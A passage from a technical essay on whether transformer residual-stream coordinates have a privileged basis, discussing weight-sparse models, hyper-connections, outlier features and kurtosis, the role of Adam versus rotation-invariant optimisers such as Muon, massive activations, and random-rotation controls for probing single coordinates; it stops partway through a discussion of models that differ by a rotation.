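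*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication on models trained on short stories, mostly confirms that sparse models yield smaller circuits, but it also shows that the search for circuits can mislead. In one circuit, a layer's write to channel 1455 identifies questions, but it does not do so in the full model. The search even found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with over 95% accuracy. These results are evidence against the search method more than against sparse training. They also matter less for channel 1249, because the errors on long lists occur in the full model.

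In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights in MLP layers rather than circuits. Each of these weights connects one neuron to one stream coordinate. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. If an ordinary model's coordinates are arbitrary, each of these weights depends on the choice of axes, which would make it hard to describe with a short rule. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the test.

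Sparsity elsewhere in a model does not give the stream's coordinates a role of their own. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model with 8,192 neurons per layer, where only the 8 with the largest values stay active for each token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could identify which new passages activate it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. But the cut-off applies only to the hidden vector, so one can still rotate the 256-coordinate stream freely.

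### Whether such a channel is a neuron

Few enough components write to and read from channel 1249 that a researcher can follow it by itself, and neurons are attractive to study largely for the same reason. Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* has public pages for browsing single stream entries, labeled "features", of an OpenAI sparse model.

Still, the channel does little computing. One attention head calculates the average, the channel holds the resulting number, and another head applies the threshold. The channel has no activation function like a neuron's. AbsTopK makes each read nonlinear, but its cut-off depends on all the channels together, and the explanation of how the circuit computes list depth does not rely on it. Gao and colleagues use "neuron" and "residual channel" as separate terms, which fits the channel's limited role. Training has made this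 coordinate worth studying, but calling it a neuron would suggest that it does the computing that the two heads do.

### Streams in several copies

Other designs widen the stream. According to *xHC* (2026), a single residual stream limits how much information can pass between layers. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead keep $n$ vectors for each token. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, a layer $F$ updates them by

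$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ blends the $n$ copies into one input of the usual size, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among the copies, and $B_l$ mixes the copies with one another.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the repeated mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model, and training became unstable. Its version requires the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one. With four copies, this version increases training time by 6.7%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses this design in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified form with four copies.

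$B_l$ keeps moving content between copies, so a single copy is no longer a running sum, but the total across all copies still is. Each column of $B_l$ adds up to 1, so mixing leaves this total unchanged. Each layer adds its output, multiplied by the sum of the entries in $C_l$, to the total.

The formula also shows that the stream can still be rotated freely, as long as every copy gets the same rotation $R$. This rotation replaces $X$ with $XR^\top$. Because $A_l$ and $B_l$ multiply $X$ from the left, they blend the rotated copies exactly as they blended the originals, and the weights inside each layer absorb $R$ as before. *DeepSeek-V4* computes $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ for each token from the normalised stream, but the weights that do this can absorb the rotation too. Giving each copy a different rotation would fail because the blend would then add vectors with different axes.

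The copies also cannot be freely blended with one another, because each entry of $A_l$ passes through its own sigmoid, which, as with sigmoid neurons, allows only reordering. If the three matrices were unrestricted and the same for every token, they could absorb any invertible mixture of the copies. With four copies of 1,000 entries, an arbitrary rotation of all 4,000 numbers would have 7,998,000 adjustable angles, whereas a rotation shared by all four copies has 499,500. The copies, like attention heads, can be renumbered but not blended, and the axes inside each copy are as arbitrary as those of an ordinary stream.

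Experiments suggest that models do use the copies differently. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four copies, set two of them to zero at a time and then restored one. When they zeroed copies 1 and 3, restoring copy 3 undid 82% of the change in the model's predictions on average, while restoring copy 1 undid 67%. The copies therefore hold overlapping information but are not interchangeable. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) creates such differences deliberately by training different copies towards different objectives.

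### A checklist

Four features of a model can give its stream coordinates a role of their own:

1. A nonlinear function on the stream. Check what happens between each addition and the next weight matrix. ReLU or AbsTopK at this point makes the axes matter to the computation, but division by length does not.
2. Sparse weights. Count the exact zeros in the matrices that read from or write to the stream. If most entries are zero, a rotation will destroy the model's simple connections.
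3. Gates for each coordinate. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) describes ResNets as a special case of highway networks, which use gates to control how much of the old stream and how much of a layer's output to pass on. When each coordinate has its own gate and the gates depend on the input, one cannot mix the coordinates. Fixed gains in normalisation are harmless because they merge into the weights.
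4. Coarse number formats. Rounding acts on each entry separately. To the nearest multiple of 4, (3, 4) becomes (4, 4), but its rotated version (5, 0) becomes (4, 0), which is (2.4, 3.2) on the original axes. *DeepSeek-V4* stores many of its MLP weights in a 4-bit format, so a rotated copy of them would need rounding again. Comparing the model's loss before and after a random rotation shows how much this matters.

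## Measuring whether training has made some coordinates unusual

Apart from rounding, a standard transformer has none of these four features, so nothing in its design favours one stream coordinate over another. In trained models, however, Tim Dettmers found a few stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah began their 2023 investigation with these "emergent outliers", which appear to contradict the claim that the axes are arbitrary.

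### Why a large feature should spread out

Under the rotation argument, the stream can contain large values, but they are very unlikely to be concentrated in single coordinates. Suppose a model represents a feature by a random direction, unrelated to the stored axes. A direction has length one, so the squares of its $d$ entries add up to one, and a typical entry has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 1,280 coordinates, that is 0.028, so a feature with a strength of 100 would change a typical coordinate by about 2.8. The chance that a random direction has any entry of size 0.5 or more is far below one in a trillion.

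If the same few coordinates have extreme values across many tokens, something in the architecture or training must treat the axes differently from other directions.

### Kurtosis

The simplest way to find outliers is to set a threshold. Elhage and colleagues ran their 200-million-parameter model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, out of 1,280. But a threshold has to suit the scale of the model, so they also measured kurtosis:

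$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ are the entries of the stream vector for one token and $\mu$ is their mean. The fourth power gives large entries much more weight than small ones, and the division removes the overall scale, so doubling every entry leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. The researchers averaged $\kappa$ over many tokens.

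If the axes are arbitrary, kurtosis should be about 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. A standard way to pick a random direction is to draw each entry from a Gaussian and rescale the result to length one. If all of a model's features lie along such directions, the stream vector is a weighted sum of them, and its entries should also look like draws from a Gaussian, because sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian. Some papers report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3, so the expected value is 0.

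For example, take a vector with 1,279 entries of size 1, half of them negative, and one entry of 20. The mean is close to zero, the squares add up to 1,679, and the fourth powers add up to 161,279. This gives

$$\kappa \approx \frac{1280 \times 161{,}279}{1679^2} \approx 73$$

A random rotation keeps the vector's length of about 41 but spreads it over all the coordinates. A typical entry is then about 1.15 in size, the largest is around 4, and the kurtosis is close to 3. Likewise, the trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 in the stored axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

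A kurtosis well above 3 is strong evidence that the axes are special, but a value of 3 does not prove that they are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model could store one feature per coordinate and still have a kurtosis of 3 if the features' values were Gaussian. They consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be absent most of the time. Kurtosis also misses small effects. If 1,279 entries are Gaussian and the last is always three times the typical size, the kurtosis is only about 3.02. Kurtosis also can't show whether a coordinate tracks anything in the text.

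Kurtosis figures from different papers are often not comparable. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one coordinate dominates, kurtosis grows in proportion to $d$, so wider models can have higher values. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of kurtosis that first averages each coordinate's squared values over many tokens and does not subtract the mean. It ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to $d$.

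Another common measure is the largest absolute value divided by the median. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that it can be misleading during training. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model, the largest value peaked halfway through training and then fell, but the ratio kept rising to about 400 because the median fell faster.

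### Rotating the stream during training

Elhage and colleagues first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers. But in the model with their modified LayerNorm, which has a single gain, the outliers remained and, if anything, became more extreme.

The other possible cause was rounding. Rotating the finished model had barely changed its loss, but rounding could still have favoured the stored axes during training. The researchers therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. The program rotated the stream's vector before each layer read it, and rotated each layer's output back before writing it to the stream. The weights could absorb these rotations, so the models could still learn the same functions, but the stream now used different axes from the weights.

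| Model | Kurtosis of the stored stream | Kurtosis in the axes that the layers read |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | The same, as the axes are the same |
| One rotation, shared by all layers | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as without rotation |
| A different rotation for every read and write | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

The running sum adds numbers along the stream's stored axes. If rounding in those additions caused the outliers, the outliers should have appeared along those axes in the shared-rotation model. They lined up with the weights' axes instead, which Elhage and colleagues took as strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis.

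With independent rotations, no two layers used the same axes, and the outliers almost disappeared. A single layer therefore contributes only a little to the outliers, which become large when many layers reinforce the same coordinates. Both rotated models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, so a transformer does not need special axes to learn well.

After these experiments, the most likely remaining cause was Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights. The researchers said they could not conclusively attribute the effect to it, because some mechanism they had not identified might also contribute.

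### Why Adam depends on the axes

At each training step, the program computes the gradient $g$, which holds one number per weight and gives the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. An optimiser turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

If the weights are rotated by $R$, so is the gradient, and an SGD step gives $Rw - \eta Rg = R(w - \eta g)$. A run that starts from rotated weights therefore remains an exact rotated copy of the original run, as Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. This also holds with momentum, which averages recent gradients. If the network itself treats all axes alike and its initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution, nothing in SGD favors the stored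 axes.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its square, and updates the weight by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. At the first step, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 for any gradient that is not tiny, so only the gradient's sign matters. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1). The rotation from the earlier examples turns this gradient into (5, 0), which gives a step proportional to (1, 0). But rotating the original step (1, 1) gives (1.4, −0.2). The two runs therefore differ after one step, even though they started from the same model in different axes.

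Adam depends on the choice of basis because it squares individual gradient entries, which gives a different result before and after a rotation. Singh (2026) tested this in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, using transformers that were identical except for rotations inside their attention heads. With plain gradient descent, the copies stayed equivalent apart from tiny numerical differences. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

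Adam works the same way if the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, so it can favour the stored axes as a group, but nothing in the algorithm favours coordinate 12 over coordinate 700.

The stored axes also help training with Adam. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model while applying Adam's updates in randomly rotated axes. Training was 16% slower when the rotation mixed all the model's weights, but no slower when it mixed only weights leading into the same neuron. This fits the earlier finding that rotating the stream does no harm, since rotating the stream also mixes far fewer weights at once than rotating all of them together. Rotations based on the structure of the gradients made training faster than it was in the original axes.

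### Changing the optimiser

Training the same model with a different optimiser tests Adam's role directly. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

One small model is enough to show that a transformer can reach a given loss without outliers, and that replacing Adam can prevent them. But Adam may not be the only cause, and large models may behave differently. SGD also differs from Adam in more than its treatment of the axes, and the SGD run was much longer.

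Kaul and colleagues separated these differences with an optimiser they call OrthoAdam. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. They compared it with other optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters:

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
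| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD runs were eight times longer than the others, but training with OrthoAdam took as many steps as training with Adam. It reached nearly the same perplexity, yet the kurtosis was 3.0. OrthoAdam differs from Adam only in the axes it uses, so this result is the best evidence that the axes of Adam's updates cause outliers.

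All five models normalised with a single gain and used a modified softmax in the attention heads. Restoring a separate gain for each coordinate raised kurtosis to 381, even with OrthoAdam. These gains can be merged into the weights of a finished model, but during training they are separate parameters, each tied to one stored axis. Restoring the ordinary softmax instead raised kurtosis to 323. This is harder to explain, because the softmax acts on token positions, not stream coordinates.

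In longer training runs with the single-gain normalisation, OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax gave an average kurtosis of 446 at the first token but only 20 at the others. Adam with the modified softmax gave 175 at the first token and 144 at the others. So the choice of optimiser mainly affects outliers throughout the text, and the choice of softmax mainly affects those at the first token.

He and colleagues also found that Adam is only part of the cause. They replaced the normalisation layers with other ways of keeping training stable, and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters using AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. At 7 billion parameters, the ordinary and modified models reached the same loss, but average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the ordinary model and peaked below 10 in the modified one. They suggest that extreme outliers in large language models come from an interaction between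 normalisation and optimisers like Adam. A larger $\epsilon$ or a lower learning rate also reduced the outliers.

### Newer optimisers

SGD is too slow for training large language models, but some faster optimisers depend less on the stored axes. Shampoo rescales the gradient with whole matrices instead of a separate number for each weight. SOAP runs AdamW in axes that it derives from the gradients and keeps updating during training. He and colleagues found that training a 125-million-parameter model with SOAP instead of AdamW reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8.

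Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become more widespread. It averages the gradients of a weight matrix into a matrix $M$ and decomposes it as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths. The update is then

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

so every direction gets the same strength. If rotations $P$ and $Q$ change the axes on the two sides of the matrix, the update becomes $P(UV^\top)Q^\top$, as *PolarAdamW* (2026) explains. This is the original update in the new axes, so Muon shares SGD's indifference to rotations.

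*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) notes that in several studies, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with the same amount of computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon or a variant of it. One might therefore expect newer models to have no outlier coordinates.

But Muon alone does not prevent unusual coordinates. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. Their models had a separate normalisation gain for each coordinate, and even in the Muon run, Adam trained the embeddings, which write directly to the stream. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026)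 describes this combination of Muon and Adam as typical.

Park and colleagues then made two more changes. They used a single gain for all coordinates, and they added learned matrices after the embedding and before the unembedding, which can spread large values over many coordinates. Either change alone reduced kurtosis considerably, but only both together brought it down to 0.04. Kurtosis stayed near zero when they trained a model on a trillion tokens. After quantisation to 4 bits, this model averaged 35.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for a model trained with Adam. Knowing which optimiser was used is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has outlier coordinates, so one has to measure them.

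### Massive activations and attention sinks

The most extreme outliers occur at only a few tokens, usually including the first. Under one common definition, which McClendon and colleagues quote, a **massive activation** is a value with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These tokens are often also **attention sinks**, which receive a large share of attention although they carry little information. Because attention weights add up to one, a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend to some token. The first token can serve this purpose because all later tokens can attend to it. Kaul and colleagues modified the softmax so that the weights can add up to less than one, which almost eliminated sinks at the first token.

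*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes huge values to a few coordinates. Later layers add comparatively little to these coordinates, so the values stay large until a layer near the end writes similar values with the opposite sign.

The values come from the gated neurons described earlier. For the tokens concerned, Swish returns almost exactly its input, so each neuron's value is close to the product of two dot products with the stream. In the affected coordinates, the MLP's output is roughly

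$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalised stream vector, $s$ is a direction that all these coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is very large. This explains why the coordinates become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

When a later layer normalises such a vector, the few huge entries account for most of its length, and the result is almost the same whatever the text. Sun and colleagues describe these vectors as "implicit parameters", which attention heads can use to create sinks. But the huge entries and the sinks are separable. Sun and colleagues could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text, and Park and colleagues found attention sinks in their model, which had no outliers.

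Researchers have not settled what triggers the large values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear abruptly in one layer, and links this to the layer's normalisation and weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. It finds that a single coordinate in the MLP's input triggers massive activations once its value passes a threshold.

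Which coordinates become massive depends on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and found that no coordinate was among the three largest in more than one run. The three largest were 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. This is expected if the optimiser favours the stored axes but no particular one. In the first run, the three coordinates were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

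The same study helps explain how Adam keeps these coordinates large. AdamW's weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that maintain the large coordinates are about a hundred times too weak to offset this decay. But Adam divides each gradient by the square root of $v$, which amplifies small but persistent gradients enough to offset it. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates survive and others shrink.

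### Special values without computation

A model can depend heavily on a massive activation, but the coordinate that holds it does not compute anything. MLP neurons produce the value, the stream stores it, and the attention heads that read it apply the softmax. Even when one coordinate works as a switch, the MLP that reads it applies the threshold. In a rotated copy of the model, the same switch would be spread across many coordinates, and the MLP would respond to it in the same way.

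The effects on attention also depend on more than one coordinate. Early in Pythia-410m's training, setting one of the surviving large coordinates to zero reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015. Setting the top three to zero together reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects.

Training has made an outlier coordinate statistically unusual, but the coordinate does no more computing than those around it, which is why Ashkboos and colleagues could remove it by rotating the residual stream.

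## Testing whether single coordinates carry meaning

A coordinate can have unusually large values without tracking anything in the text. To check, researchers usually record its value over many inputs and look for a property that it follows, such as tense or sentiment. For example, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used trained classifiers to search for linguistic information in single entries of the vectors that BERT, XLNet and two versions of ELMo produce. It found that entries specialised in words were more common in the lower layers, and entries specialised in syntax were more common in the higher ones.

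The difficulty is that a search of this kind can succeed even in a model whose axes are completely arbitrary.

### Why a matching coordinate is weak evidence

Suppose a model with 768 stream coordinates represents "past tense" along a random direction that accounts for a quarter of the stream's variance, with the rest spread evenly. A typical coordinate then gets a quarter of its variance from tense, so its correlation with tense is $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. The direction's largest entry is usually about 3.4 times the typical size, and the coordinate with that entry has a correlation of about 0.89. A researcher who searched all 768 coordinates would therefore find a convincing "past tense coordinate", even though the direction was random.

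A quarter of the variance is a lot for one feature, but even a feature with 1% would give a best correlation of about 0.32. Checking the result on new text would not help, because the correlation is real even though it doesn't show that the stored axes are special.

The right control is to multiply all the recorded vectors by a random rotation, search the new coordinates in the same way, and repeat this with several rotations. Rotation preserves the information in the vectors, the distances between them and the number of coordinates to search. If the original coordinates do no better than the rotated ones, the model represents the property, but not in a way that is tied to its coordinate axes.

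This control comes from research on image networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues counted the units that matched labelled visual concepts and found fewer after a rotation. Godfrey and colleagues later used the same approach in the ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt comparison described earlier.

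Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared stream coordinates with other sets of directions in GPT-2 medium. For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens that had it and 5,000 that did not, and measured how well the best single direction in each set separated them. One concept was whether a token repeats an earlier one. After the attention heads of layer 5, the best stream coordinate classified 62% of tokens correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The stream's singular vectors are an alternative set of axes based on how the stream vectors vary, and the best of these also reached 62%. The best reading vector of an MLP neuron reached 94%.

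GPT-2 medium has four times as many neurons per layer as stream coordinates, so the search had more reading vectors than coordinates to choose from. This cannot explain much of the difference, since the singular vectors of the matrix of reading vectors also reached only 62%. Kearney did not test random rotations, but in this case the stored coordinates did no better than another set of axes for the same vectors.

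### Information a model contains and information it uses

Even a coordinate that passes the rotation control may hold information the model never uses. Antverg and Belinkov studied this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021). They looked at grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense in nine languages, using M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT whose layers output 768 numbers per token.

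They ranked the 768 entries by relevance to each property in three ways. One ranking used the weights of a linear classifier, and another used the accuracy of a classifier that assumes Gaussian data. The simplest ranked entries by how much their averages differed between values of the property, such as masculine and feminine.

Researchers normally judge a ranking of coordinates by how well a classifier performs using only the top-ranked ones. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this performance depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the quality of the ranking. In some cases, one of their two classifiers was more accurate with a reversed ranking than the other was with its own ranking in the original order.

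They then changed the entries inside the model and observed its predictions. Setting entries to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 without changing the error rate. Shifting the entries towards another value of the property worked much better:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the average vector for words with the current value, such as masculine, $q(z')$ is the average for words with the new value, and $\alpha_i$ is larger for higher-ranked entries. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 entries in the simplest ranking gave an error rate of 49%, and in 37% of all predictions the model produced the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 entries gave an error rate of 1%, and the model never produced the right word with the wrong gender.

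The simplest ranking usually gave worse classifier results than the other two, but changing the entries it ranked highest usually had the largest effect on M-BERT's predictions. The entries that best allow a classifier to predict a property are therefore not always the ones the model uses.

The baseline in this experiment was a random ranking of the same coordinates, not a random rotation, so the result does not show that M-BERT's axes are special. Even if the difference between two average vectors lay in a random direction, its 50 largest entries out of 768 would hold about a third of its squared length. Since $\alpha_i$ was as high as 8, shifting those entries could have a large effect in any set of axes. BERT models also normalise the running total itself and apply a separate gain to each coordinate, so the rotation argument applies less exactly to them than to later models.

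### Twelve language models under rotation

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation control to 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They chose models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba families. Mamba models are not transformers, but they also have a residual stream.

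The researchers ran each model on sentences or single words and averaged the stream vectors over the tokens, so that each coordinate had one value per sentence or word. They compared these values with three kinds of target:

- the stream coordinates of another language model, for 627 sentences
- brain scans of nine people reading the same sentences, taken from the brain's language areas and divided into small volumes called voxels
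- linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

The matching score pairs each column $Y_j$ of the target with the single coordinate that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on a training set. It then averages the correlations of these pairs on held-out data:

$$s(X,Y) = \frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j} \sigma_j\,\rho_{\text{test}}\big(X_{m(j)},\,Y_j\big), \qquad m(j) = \arg\max_i \big|\rho_{\text{train}}(X_i, Y_j)\big|$$

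Here $d_Y$ is the number of target columns, $\rho$ is the correlation, and $\sigma_j$ is its sign on the training set. Coordinate 12 of one model can be matched with coordinate 700 of another, so the score does not depend on how a model numbers its coordinates.

The researchers rotated the stream vectors gradually to see how the score depends on the axes. Any rotation consists of turns in separate two-dimensional planes, so turning each plane through $\alpha$ times its full angle carries out a fraction $\alpha$ of the rotation. The axes are the stored ones at $\alpha = 0$ and completely random at $\alpha = 1$. The researchers used ten random rotations and eleven values of $\alpha$ for each comparison.

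The researchers also searched for the rotation with the highest matching score. Their program started from the stored axes and adjusted the rotation step by step to raise the score on training data. They then measured the score on held-out data.

| Target | Stored axes minus random rotation | Comparisons with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 (0.27 against 0.25) | 12 of 12 |
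| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.011 (0.065 against 0.054) | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.019 (0.071 against 0.052) | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category for a noun ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of how strongly words involve the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
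| Ratings of words' emotional content | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The stored axes scored higher on average than random ones for every target, and the score fell as the rotation increased. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed matched each other best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score about as much as it did for the other pairs. The brain scores are low partly because the scans are noisy. The researchers used the most reliable voxels, but even there, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had average correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131.

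The advantage on the smaller set of brain scans becomes marginal if only positive correlations count as matches. De Varda and colleagues trace this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all the coordinates lean the same way along one shared direction.

De Varda and colleagues also used linear regression to predict each linguistic property from all the coordinates at once. In every model, the regression weights had higher kurtosis in the stored axes than after random rotation, so fewer coordinates carried most of the weight. The researchers conclude that a model reads each property from a small set of coordinates. But they fitted these weights themselves rather than taking them from the model's own weight matrices, so Antverg and Belinkov's distinction applies here too.

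The advantage of the stored axes develops during training. The researchers compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the average difference between stored and random axes was 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the end it was 0.014, with the largest increase after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. One would expect this if the architecture favours no axes but something in training, possibly the Adam optimiser, does.

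### How far the axes are from arbitrary

De Varda and colleagues call the stored axes "partially canonical". Their results rule out fully arbitrary axes, for which a random rotation would give the same score, and fully canonical axes, for which no rotation would give a higher one. The term covers everything between these extremes, so the size of the effect matters.

In the comparison between language models, random axes score about 92% as high as the stored axes, so most of the similarity found by matching single coordinates would also appear in random directions. For the two sets of brain scans, the figures are 83% and 73%.

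The best rotation scored higher than the stored axes for every model and target. With all voxels in the language areas included, the scores for random, stored and best axes were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 on the larger set of sentences, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 on the smaller one. In both cases, the stored axes scored about 35% of the way from random to best. The paper describes the distance to the best rotation as larger for the other targets.

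The linguistic tasks have only 23 target columns in total, while even the smallest models have 768 coordinates. A rotation can therefore align a separate axis with nearly every property, provided the directions for those properties are close to perpendicular. For this reason, the best rotation should not be taken as a set of natural axes in the model. One rotation fitted to all the tasks at once did as well as separate rotations, scoring 0.78 for grammatical sentences. This mainly shows that the stream contains directions that track these properties well, and that the stored axes mostly don't align with them.

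### Outlier coordinates as a possible cause

A few outlier coordinates could give the stored axes an advantage even if all the other coordinates were arbitrary. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation across sentences 20 times that of each of the others. A random rotation spreads this variation from that one coordinate to all of them, where it makes up about a third of the variance (400 parts in 1,167). The correlation between a typical rotated coordinate and anything unrelated to the outlier then falls by about 19%. Picking the best match would recover some of this loss, but the drop could still be as large as some of those in the table.

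De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because huge values at these tokens had inflated the results. This removes many massive activations, but not coordinates that are large throughout the text. They also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. If they did this before the rotation, as the order of their description suggests, no single coordinate could dominate the rotated coordinates.

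Outliers could also contribute by matching one another unusually well across models. In the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, outliers made up as much as 4.7% of the coordinates in a typical layer. If outliers scored 0.45 higher in the stored axes than after a rotation, they would account for the whole average difference of 0.021 between language models.

The timing is some evidence against this explanation. In the Pythia-410m run that McClendon and colleagues examined, the three largest coordinates were in place after about 4,000 steps, long before most of the increase that de Varda and colleagues found. Deleting the outlier coordinates and repeating the comparison would test the explanation directly, but the paper reports no such test, so outliers could still explain at least part of the effect.

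### Vision networks and the brain

The matching method comes from *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), who studied the brain's sensory areas and artificial networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found consistent axes across people, across networks with different designs, and between brain areas and networks that process the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the stored axes in these systems are much closer to the best rotation than those in language models.

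De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same vector to serve many purposes at once, from word endings to reasoning, which would make it harder for each property to have its own axis. A simpler explanation is that the channels of convolutional image networks are usually computing units and stream coordinates are not. Measuring the MLP neurons of the same language models with the same score would help separate the two explanations. Activation functions may not explain everything, however. Robinson (2025) found that whether specialised, brain-like neurons emerge depends on training and not strictly on architecture.

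### Models that differ by a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) appears to contradict de Varda and colleagues. McCann ran nine independently trained Pythia-70m models on the same text and compared eight with the ninth at seven points in the stream, each time computing the rotation $R$ that brings one model's stream vectors as close as possible to the other's.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild stream vectors from a code in which most entries are zero. When McCann trained one on the first model and applied it to the others, its reconstructions from the third layer onwards were worse than guessing the average vector. After McCann rotated the other models' vectors by $R$, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variance.

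McCann then tested whether $R$ looks like a random rotation, starting with its distance from the identity matrix $I$, which would leave every coordinate where it is:

$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$$

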